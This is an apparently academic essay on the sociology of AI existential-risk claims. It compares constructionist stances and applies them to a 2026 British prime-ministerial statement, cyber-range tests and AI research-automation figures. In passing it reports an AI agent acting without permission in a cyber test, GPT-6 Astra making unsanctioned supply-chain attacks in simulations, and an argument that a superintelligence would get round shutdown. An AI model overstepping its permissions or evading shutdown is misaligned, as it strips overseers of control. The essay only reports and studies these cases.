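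These are fair observations about how the papers persuade, and someone agnostic about AI risk could have made all of them. Bareis and his colleagues even say that such futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged for plausibility. In their conclusion, however, they call these futures speculative "wishful-worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and contrast them with plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize.

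The review doesn't provide enough support for that verdict. A forecast that ignores the supply of chips is incomplete, but chips may be plentiful. Showing that shortages would prevent the forecast from coming true requires an estimate of those shortages. The main estimate that Bareis and colleagues cite comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that hardware was improving more slowly and research was becoming less productive. They count Thorstad among a few "reflective exceptions" and do not question his claims the way they question the forecasts of catastrophe.

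Oldenburg and Papyshev are even less careful about society. They take present harms and the power of large technology companies as given, which is reasonable for the harms that courts and journalists have documented. But they also write that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped to move the "AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policy. Andreessen is an unlikely supporter of that agenda, since his manifesto, as they describe it, ridicules such worries and treats regulation as an obstacle to progress. The same three readers would probably not have accepted a claim like this about the behaviour of machines.

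Bareis and his colleagues defend their doubts by arguing that a forecast is more convincing when it starts from known facts about money, politics and materials, because people with an agenda can't manipulate it as easily. This is a good rule, but they do not apply it to their own statements about politics and public attention. They also chose the two databases because indexed journals should have high standards, then noticed that critics of AI risk seem to publish elsewhere. Their review therefore cannot show whether the critics argue any better.

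A writer can also dispute the forecasts openly. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, broke the argument for extinction into steps, from an "intelligence explosion" to superintelligence to a lethal conflict of goals, and objected that nobody had observed the phenomena it requires between 2023 and 2025. This is debunking, and El Louadi presents it as such. Because the premise is dated, a reader in late 2026 knows to check it against newer systems before accepting the conclusion.

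### Explaining believers and doubters

Bareis and his colleagues end with a list of questions for readers of work on AI risk. One is whether its authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. That is a reasonable question, but sceptics also have careers and funders, and the list includes no question about their interests. Woolgar had objected to similarly selective doubt in the sociology of science.

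In the talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos applies doubt more widely, treating both "AI" and "existential risk" as contested terms. Galanos uses the method that sociologists of technology had applied to the bicycle. The analyst identifies the groups that care about an object, shows that it means different things to them, and follows the contest until one meaning prevails. Neural network researchers, for example, once avoided the label "AI" because they feared inflated expectations. Hinton later embraced it, and Galanos thinks this helped make "AI" and neural networks nearly synonymous.

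Galanos is less sceptical about expertise. According to the talk's abstract, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy despite having "little to no AI programming knowledge". That may be true, but it counts against them only if programming is the relevant skill, and someone who can build a neural network does not necessarily know how governments or criminals will use it. Hinton has the technical knowledge, yet he appears in the abstract mainly as an actor in the rise of his own field. If a lack of expertise makes Hawking's warnings less credible, Hinton's expertise should count in his favour.

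Galanos also wants to avoid political quietism, a common complaint about this method, by looking for people who were pushed aside as AI took shape. To do this, an analyst has to decide who deserved a say, which means making some claims about society.

People who believe in the danger explain away disagreement too. MIRI complains in its text that AI laboratories and researchers are not approaching the problem "in an effective and serious way". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, gave a fuller explanation in a 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases and global risks. He argued that people who have never lived through a flood often fail to insure against one, and that nobody has lived through the end of humanity. He added that people care little more about a million deaths than about a thousand. Yudkowsky takes the danger as given and tries to explain the indifference to it, whereas critics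 of "hype" try to explain the alarm.

Yudkowsky also advised showing that opponents have the facts wrong before explaining their view by a psychological error, since otherwise the psychology hardly matters. Both sides would benefit from this advice. Joel Best worked in this order when he first looked for evidence that children had been murdered and then asked why people believed in the murders. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's account of indifference is only as good as his case for the danger, which he made in a separate chapter of the same book.

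### Sociological studies from 2026

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) treat the two kinds of harm alike, at least at first. They looked for "frames", the schemas through which people interpret events, in about 371,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals conducted in 2021 and 2023. Software grouped words that people use in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled each group. "Bias" covered words such as "discrimination" and "stereotypes", and "Existential Risk" covered "destroy" and "wipe out". The study puts both on the same list of issues and marks neither as more real.

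The interviews are harder to report as neutrally. The researchers write that some developers "acknowledged" how difficult it is to reduce harms such as bias. People can acknowledge only what is true, so the verb implies that bias is a fact. Another interviewee had told the researchers that there was no such thing as bias in an AI, and they implicitly reject his view by writing "acknowledged" instead of the neutral "said".

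The researchers make a larger assumption in their opening question, which asks how people can make sense of the "rapid takeoff" of AI. Interviewees complained that they could not keep up, and the researchers treat it as fact that the technology was moving fast. They are right, but articles and interviews could not have shown it. Heavy news coverage of a slow-moving subject might have produced much the same complaints.

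*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) draws the line between fact and claim at a different point. The paper criticises scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control little by little as companies and governments hand over work and decisions to AI. It objects that these scenarios project technical trends forward and leave out the people who would resist. The paper calls the technological singularity, the moment when AI takes off beyond human control, a "putative technological threshold", but it describes protest, counter-protest and resistance to pressure as "recurrent causal processes".

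Both are predictions about a society that does not yet exist. Jedlička has some reason to trust the social ones more, because historians have recorded how people reacted to earlier technologies, but says that these historical comparisons are mainly heuristic. One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate a reaction from its cause. If customers believe a bank is failing and withdraw their money, the bank will fail. To call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, one needs to know that the bank was sound beforehand. Likewise, to say that the expectation of powerful AI caused unrest, and not AI itself, one needs to know what AI was doing at the time.

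The term "ontological gerrymandering" does not seem to have entered this literature, although Woolgar published an article on sociology and artificial intelligence in 1985, the same year as the critique. *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (Gane and Burrows, 2026) still cites that article. A comparison of where authors draw the line between fact and claim suggests that the charge nevertheless fits much of this work.

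| Work | Treated as a claim | Treated as fact | Is the line defended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Danger of extinction | Present harms; models cannot reason | Yes, from the models of 2023 |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | The futures of all three camps | Some harms are observable, others speculative | Partly |
| Bareis and colleagues | Forecasts of catastrophe | Present harms, company power, diverted attention | The doubts are, the facts mostly are not |
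| Galanos | Meanings of "AI" and "existential risk" | Who has relevant expertise | No |
| Yudkowsky | Reasons for unconcern | The danger | In a separate chapter |
| Anthis and colleagues | Frames, including bias and existential risk | Rapid progress in AI | No |
| Jedlička | Technological singularity | Recurring social reactions | Partly, from history |

A study may draw the line between fact and claim in the right place without defending it. Anthis and his colleagues were right about rapid progress, though they gave no argument for it. Hanna and Bender did argue for their view of language models, which turned out to be wrong. Most readers would accept without argument that the police have arrested innocent people because of faulty software, since there are court records. But when a study doesn't defend the line, readers lose the chance to notice when it needs to move.

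### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Several of these authors assume that people who worry about extinction pay less attention to harms already happening. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* later disputed the editorial. Jecker (2024) argued in a bioethics paper that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats. Bareis and his colleagues go further and say that spending resources on one future "inevitably" takes them from something else.

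This is a causal claim. It implies that if people had talked less about extinction, governments and the public would have done more about biased software or deepfakes. The word "distraction" also contains a judgement. A fire alarm takes attention away from a lecture, but it is a distraction only if there is no fire. Researchers can measure whether attention moved, but whether it should have depends on how serious the danger is, which is the original dispute.

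Swoboda and colleagues examined the causal part by setting the argument out in steps. Its defenders say that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame the debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

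A second premise is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms if it has these effects. For each effect, Swoboda and his colleagues ask whether it has occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion as the warnings multiplied. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They call the distraction claim "largely unsupported", although they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a loss of control.

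The paper is persuasive about investment, but its examples from politics are weaker, because Newsom might have signed even more bills on present harms if the bill on catastrophic harms had never reached his desk. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. By Bareis's list of questions, that affiliation is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it does not make the reasoning wrong.

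Swoboda and his colleagues are also less demanding about machines than about society. Elsewhere in the paper they consider the argument that people could stop a dangerous superintelligence by refusing it resources or switching it off. They reply that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at planning and persuasion, and so would probably find a way round such attempts. The critics had granted that such a machine might exist, but not that it could get electricity and chips without human help, and a definition cannot settle whether it could. Bareis's team does the opposite, demanding evidence for claims about machines and being more trusting about society.

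The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in the United States and Britain in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

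The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely throughout. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such fall.

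These results make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines drive out worries about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about attention over months. Participants can also give ten points to every danger on the list, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction has less time for deepfakes. The paper's title is therefore too strong. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' causal claim but kept the critics' vocabulary, calling the existential danger "largely speculative" and the others "real and present".

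Funding is a better test of scarcity, and the early figures do not show a decline. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, a grant of $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the publicity, and the totals don't show what the foundations would have given without it.

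Some critics say the distraction is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives warn of future catastrophe so that present harms look small and only they seem able to control the technology. He contrasts them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning of extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

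The comparison of documents relies on the constancy premise, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, so officials may have changed their view of the risks because the technology had changed. The appeal to interests is also too flexible. If executives protect profits both by denying a danger and by announcing one, profits do not explain why they do one rather than the other. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have made AI companies legally liable for catastrophes, which is an odd result for a strategy meant to keep regulators away. Kayser-Bril could answer that the bill failed while the voluntary rules survived. Companies may well have used the warnings opportunistically, but that would not make the warnings false. His own organisation, AlgorithmWatch, has been more measured. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp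 object to the emphasis on superintelligence but say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously as well as current ones.

Attention to the danger has since grown greatly. Fortune (2026) reports that a warning by Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days in September 2026. A "nearly identical" post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. The magazine attributed the difference to reach and a more receptive public, and not obviously to the argument. But AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime, so the same words may have described a more pressing situation. View counts also cannot show what people would otherwise have read.

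A better test of the distraction claim would measure a limited resource, such as hours of committee hearings. A researcher could compare legislatures that took up extinction risk from AI after May 2023 with similar ones that did not, and count the hours each spent on discrimination and deepfakes before and after. If those hours fell only in the legislatures that took up extinction risk, the critics would have good evidence that attention had moved. They would still have to argue that legislators were right to divide their attention as they had before.

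## What each stance lets a sociologist say about AI risk

Public alarm about AI grew between Jan Leike's warning of May 2024 and Jacob Coxon's of September 2026, but AI systems also became far more capable. A sociologist therefore cannot argue, as Spector and Kitsuse did about marijuana, that the thing stayed the same and only its definition changed. The catastrophe people fear also lies in the future, so there are no cases to count, whereas Best could search newspapers for cases of poisoned sweets. These limits apply to strict and contextual constructionists, and to anyone who follows Puddephatt's rule of suspending judgement where experts still disagree.

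### How AI changed

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 its newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the index and three other measures to date a clear speed-up to 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

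Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability by building imitation company networks, known as cyber ranges, and letting a model try to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. According to the institute, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The institute then made a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

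Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results do not show what a criminal could do with the public version. Progress was also uneven. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 14 per cent, but neither solved any in the hardest class.

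These results rule out the statement that AI stayed the same. They do not show that the danger of catastrophe grew at the same rate, because the ability to break into a network is at most one part of that danger. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and companies may also improve their safeguards. A sociologist who cites the tests to show that people were right to become more afraid also needs to argue how hacking leads to catastrophe, and that argument is itself part of the dispute.

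The constancy premise still works for very short periods. The models on sale on 29 November 2026 were probably much the same on 1 December, so if newspapers printed more about AI risk on the later date, new information might explain the increase, but better models do not. The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November but published the results on 1 December. Readers who changed their minds that day were responding to something they had just learned about an unchanged model.

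Over longer periods, even the estimated rate of change is unstable. The institute measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. A sociologist who wrote in January that concern was outpacing the technology would have been relying on an estimate that the institute had revised by the next month.

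### A danger with no past cases

Best could draw on 27 years of Halloweens, but no comparable record exists for AI. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the institute published its results, and the earlier years without catastrophe are mostly evidence about weaker systems.

Waiting longer would not help much either. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. A year without a catastrophe is then 99 per cent likely if Hubinger is right and certain if there is no danger, so it hardly helps anyone choose between the two views. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 per cent likely on Hubinger's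 figure.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Programmers spent years repairing old software before 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, people disagreed about whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small. If governments restrict AI because of the warnings and the next decade passes quietly, later sociologists will face the same disagreement and won't be able to treat the quiet decade as proof that the alarm was baseless.

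Researchers can still measure things that bear on the danger. The AI Security Institute has published a report on an AI agent that acted without permission during a cyber test. It has also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Specialists disagree about how much they can infer from such incidents about the chance of a catastrophe.

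### What the Prime Minister said

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other parliamentary committees question the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a press notice from the Prime Minister's Office (2026), gave the main point as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wanted the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these principles during Britain's presidency in 2027.

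Burnham relied on a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The MP who had raised the subject published a transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), that distinguishes the words Burnham read out from those he added. Much of the exchange concerned recursive self-improvement, which the letter defines as AI building more capable AI without any human involvement.

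### A strict analysis

A strict constructionist could write about the statement like this:

Burnham presented himself as passing on a warning. He read out two passages of the institute's letter, said that he had taken "considerable advice", and reported that people in the AI companies were themselves becoming worried. The letter presents its conclusion as "highly uncertain". Burnham added that recursive self-improvement appeared to have come "a lot closer in recent months". He linked this prospect to a more familiar problem by citing a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he answered the charge of alarmism before anyone had made it. His principles describe a problem that governments and companies can manage together. Twelve days earlier, campaigners had described it as one company's reckless race, in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic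 for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Nothing in this passage depends on whether AI is dangerous. The same analyst could also trace how the news reported Burnham's words. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the phrase "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the institute's letter, but in the transcript Burnham says it himself, between two quotations. *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans* (2026), which appeared on the summary site AIAIAI.FYI less than an hour after the press notice, describes an institute "finding" that self-improvement had "sped up sharply", turning a possibility that had come closer into a process already under way. The press notice described the world as "approaching" a tipping point, while the headline of ABC News' *UK's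 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) says the world is already there.

Before calling the Reuters attribution a mistake, the analyst should check that the phrase does not occur elsewhere in the letter. Strict constructionists can do this because it is a question about a document. They can also say that the claim lost its uncertainty as it was repeated. They cannot say that readers were misled about AI, because the headline could have been more accurate than the letter.

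The term "recursive self-improvement" deserves its own study. AIAIAI.FYI explains it as AI systems helping to improve themselves, which had plainly begun. The letter reserves it for AI that needs no people at all. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell the real thing from routine AI development, so specialists had not agreed on where it starts. A strict constructionist can show that speakers who seem to agree are using different definitions, or that an apparent dispute about facts is only about a word. This work is useful, and it's easier for someone who isn't trying to decide which definition is best.

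A strict constructionist can also analyze what an account of a problem leaves out. In the same month, human rights groups were pressing the government for a law on discrimination by AI systems, but none of the four principles mentions discrimination. The analyst can report the omission and any complaints about it, but cannot say that Burnham had his priorities wrong.

To explain why Burnham spoke in November and not in July, a strict constructionist can report Burnham's own explanation, that advice and conversations had changed the government's posture, and trace who wrote to whom. The analysis does not cover whether the advice changed because AI had changed.

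### A contextual analysis

A contextual constructionist would try to answer that question:

According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, AI was not a priority for Burnham when he was about to take office. Britain's turn to lead the G20 then gave him an international role to prepare for. By late September, heads of state had jointly called for control of the most advanced AI, and campaigners had responded by demanding immediate limits on self-improvement (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). MPs published a report on AI safety in November, and a cyberattack forced a ministry's services offline days before the hearing. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The letter's statement that AI companies use AI to build their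 next models was therefore well supported. The press notice's suggestion that development might soon involve "little or no human at all" went well beyond this evidence.

The percentages come from OpenAI's report of 18 November, *Research acceleration* (2026), and a contextual analyst has to explain what they measure. The 46 per cent is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of all research. Success also varied widely by task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents managed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying that people are "still central" to AI development.

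The 46 per cent figure is still far from research without people. If all of OpenAI's research consisted of such tasks, and agents did their 46 per cent instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54), compared with 1.3 times on the March figure (1 ÷ 0.77). The true speed-up could be smaller, because much research is harder to hand over, or larger, because AI also helps people with tasks it can't finish alone. Either way, the work that only people can do would still limit the speed of research. But the doubling in seven months also matters, so an analyst who quoted only the remaining 54 per cent would be as selective as one who quoted only the rise.

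OpenAI gave another figure that is easy to misunderstand, saying that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not mean 3.1 times as much research. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In an earlier report under the same main title, published in September, OpenAI itself wrote that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks.

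The company measured its own agents, so a contextual analyst should mention its interests. Those interests conflict, because high figures may impress investors but also invite regulation. It's more useful to ask whether outsiders can repeat the measurement.

Burnham's statistic needs similar care. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times wrote that there "were" more such attacks. Reports can rise because attacks rise, because more victims report them, or because officials have learned to look for signs of AI. A contextual constructionist could compare the increase with the trend in all reported attacks and ask how the centre decides that AI was involved. A strict constructionist could point out the missing word "reported" but could not go on to judge whether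 attacks had risen.

The models improved between July and November while the G20 presidency came closer, so the British case alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. Comparing Britain with other countries would help, since they had much the same news about AI but no presidency to prepare for. If their leaders made similar statements that autumn, the change in AI is the better explanation. The joint call by heads of state is some evidence for this, though governments also copy one another.

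### An analysis by the live-dispute rule

Someone who follows Puddephatt's rule would divide the statement into what specialists accept and what they contest:

AI systems have improved quickly, and companies use them to build the next ones. Specialists accept both points, so an analyst can treat both as fact. Specialists disagree about whether AI could build better AI without people, and about whether its abilities will grow faster than the means of controlling it, so the analyst should take no position on either question. The analyst instead studies how different groups interpret the same progress. The institute's directors see it as grounds for a warning, with a large margin of uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute uses it to condemn a company, and begins its statement with "Experts agree". OpenAI expects automated research to make AI cheaper and safer, but says rapid self-improvement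 may not be an outcome to pursue.

This analysis is close to Williams's study of fracking, and it avoids the strict constructionist's awkward silence about whether AI has improved. But Burnham's case differs from the fracking dispute. Puddephatt's rule assumes rival camps of experts, whereas De Zoete and Burnikell disagree with nobody in their letter. They hold a belief and say that they are very unsure of it. An analyst who reports only that "experts warn" of a loss of control, or only that "experts are divided", leaves out this uncertainty, so it is best to report how confident each expert claims to be.

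The rule also gives little guidance on claims that nobody has yet examined. Burnham's office said that the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI, and that investigations were continuing. Nobody disputed this in the hearing, but it had not been established either. Experts can be silent because they all agree or because they haven't looked, and it would be reckless to assume they agree when they haven't looked.

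Time is a bigger problem here than it was with climate change. In November, specialists could reasonably doubt that any model would break into a hardened network with no planted weakness. That was much harder to doubt after the institute's results of 1 December, and Henry de Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Journals often take a year or more to publish an article, so if a sociologist sorts claims into settled and disputed in December, some of them will probably be in the wrong group by the time anyone reads the article.

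### Which sentences each stance permits

The six kinds of sentence below are common in writing about AI risk.

| Sentence | Strict | Contextual | Live-dispute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Burnham said that humans must keep control of AI." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The issue gained attention because ..." | Only from what claimants did and the reasons they gave | Yes, including changes in AI, with evidence | Yes, using facts that specialists accept |
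| "The newspaper misreported the figure." | Yes, if it differs from the source quoted | Yes, and may also check the source | Yes, and may correct the source where specialists agree |
| "The concern is disproportionate." | No | Only with an estimate of the danger and a stated standard | No, while specialists dispute the danger |
| "The risk is real." | No | Only as far as the evidence goes | For AI-assisted hacking, yes; for extinction, no |
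| "The risk is unreal." | No | Only as far as the evidence goes | No, while specialists dispute it |

A published figure can be wrong because someone misreported the source or because the source itself was wrong. If a headline reported OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays as 3.1 times as much research, a strict constructionist could show the error by comparing the headline with the report. If OpenAI had miscounted the workdays, only someone prepared to examine its agents could find out. Strict constructionists can therefore correct more errors than people often suppose, but they have to trust the source they compare with or say that they have not checked it.

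The last two rows are harder to apply because "real" has more than one meaning. A person who calls the risk of extinction real may mean that the chance is above zero, that it is large enough to act on, or that catastrophe will come unless somebody prevents it. Hubinger's 10 per cent figure supports the first two meanings but not the third. Calling the risk unreal means ruling out even a small chance. The lack of past cases cannot do that, just as a house that has never burned down may still be at risk from faulty wiring.

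A contextual constructionist may use any of the six sentences, but they are harder to support for AI than for Halloween, where Best could search newspapers for cases. Calling the fear of extinction disproportionate requires estimating the chance of an unprecedented event, and experts' estimates differ widely. Even a small chance of losing everyone may also deserve a good deal of worry. Without an estimate of the risk and a standard for how much worry it deserves, a contextual analyst can in practice say no more on this question than a strict one, and should say so. The same conditions apply to the claim that people are not worried enough.

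### From the origin of a concern to its truth

No stance lets a sociologist infer that a concern about AI is unfounded from the fact that it was constructed. A strict constructionist cannot call the concern unfounded at all, because that is a judgement about the condition. A contextual constructionist can, but only with evidence about AI, which a history of the concern does not provide. Under the live-dispute rule, the question stays open because experts disagree. If they ever agreed that there was no danger, their reasons would support the conclusion, and the fact that the concern was constructed would add no further support.

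These arguments share a logical fault, which is to treat the fact that people constructed a concern as evidence about whether the danger is real. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Somebody has to make claims about any condition before it becomes a social problem, whether the condition is asbestos or satanic cults. People are therefore certain to have constructed the concern whether or not the danger is real, and learning that they did doesn't change the odds that it is.

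More specific facts about a warning's origins can matter. If a campaign group would have issued the same warning whatever the latest evidence showed, the warning is no guide to that evidence, and readers should stop relying on it. But this is no reason to think the warning is false, so readers should return to the view they would hold without it.

The AI Security Institute has an interest in the subject, since an institute that tests AI can expect to matter more when ministers are worried. The government had just committed another £500 million to a package that included testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences. The institute nevertheless published GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in every attempt on Zero Energy, which counts against the possible criticism that it was bound to find danger. A test that some models fail is informative about those that pass, whatever its makers hoped to find.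 The letter's forecast is harder to defend in this way because no result available in 2026 could have contradicted it, so it should rest more on the reasons given and less on the institute's name.

The reverse inference, "experts are worried, so it is no construction", also confuses constructed with false. People usually draw it to defend a concern against a dismissive sociologist, and they have a point if the sociologist has made the same mistake. Experts were worried about AI well before 2026, as the 2023 extinction statement showed, but AI was still not a priority for Burnham when he was about to enter Downing Street. Before it became a matter for his government, people had to write letters, hold hearings and get it onto an international agenda. A strict constructionist can study all of this without deciding whether the experts are right.

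Contextual constructionists treat experts' worry as evidence about the danger, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the experts came to worry. A hundred researchers who reached the same view separately provide stronger evidence than a hundred who read the same essay. Sociologists can still ask why the worry took one form and not another, for example why Burnham spoke of control and said little about jobs. The live-dispute rule does not justify the inference either. Experts disagree about extinction, so their worry does not settle the matter, and if they came to agree, sociologists could still study how people had made the claim.

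The Future of Life Institute's statement opens with "Experts agree", which is a way of making a claim. The phrase encourages readers to treat the matter as settled and move on to what should be done about Anthropic. A sociologist of any persuasion can point this out, but it would be unfair to single out alarmed campaigners, since companies and sceptics cite experts too.

### What a study has to disclose

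A strict constructionist has to say exactly which condition the study leaves open. A sociologist who suspends judgement only about catastrophe may report that AI systems improved quickly, much as a historian of Lowell's campaign may report that the Board of Charities existed. But Burnham's argument for the danger starts from that improvement, so reporting it means accepting part of the argument. A sociologist who also suspends judgement about progress can't use progress, or the lack of it, to explain anything. Either choice is coherent as long as the sociologist states it openly and keeps to it. The sociologist also needs to tell readers that taking no position on the danger doesn't mean doubting it, because many will otherwise assume that it does.

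The contextual constructionist has more to disclose because this stance relies on more claims about actual conditions. An account of Burnham's statement that cites the 46 per cent should give the month, name OpenAI as the source, and explain that its researchers had handed over the tasks. It should name the circumstances the author considered and set aside, and hold claims about politicians' motives to the same standard as claims about machines. It should also say what would change the conclusion. For instance, if OpenAI's agents were completing nearly all such tasks by the following autumn, the judgement that "little or no human" went beyond the evidence would need revising.

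Under the live-dispute rule, the author has to disclose who counted as an expert and on what date. An author who counted only company engineers, or only academic critics, could make almost any part of Burnham's statement look settled or disputed.

Even a study that discloses all this may become part of the dispute. OpenAI's November report did so within days, and TechRadar drew two headlines from it, one about agents that finish 46 per cent of long research tasks and another about agents that stumble on software engineering. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed the report that he and other MPs had published a couple of weeks earlier. A sociologist's article could be used in the same way. An industry lobbyist might cite a strict study called "The Construction of AI Risk" as evidence that the danger is imaginary, and a campaigner might cite a contextual one to show that academics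 have confirmed it.

Authors can make such uses harder by stating the study's main limitation in the title or abstract, where journalists will see it, and by writing "Burnham said" instead of "warned" or "claimed". They cannot prevent misuse altogether. Suppose a minister cites a study of exaggerated headlines to justify cutting the AI Security Institute's budget. The institute would test fewer models and might miss a dangerous one, so the study would have affected the condition whose existence its author declined to judge. The author could write to the minister that the study did not examine whether AI was dangerous. Strict constructionism allows this letter because it concerns only the study, but the letter would weaken the minister's case, and a later historian would have to count it as one of the claims in the dispute.
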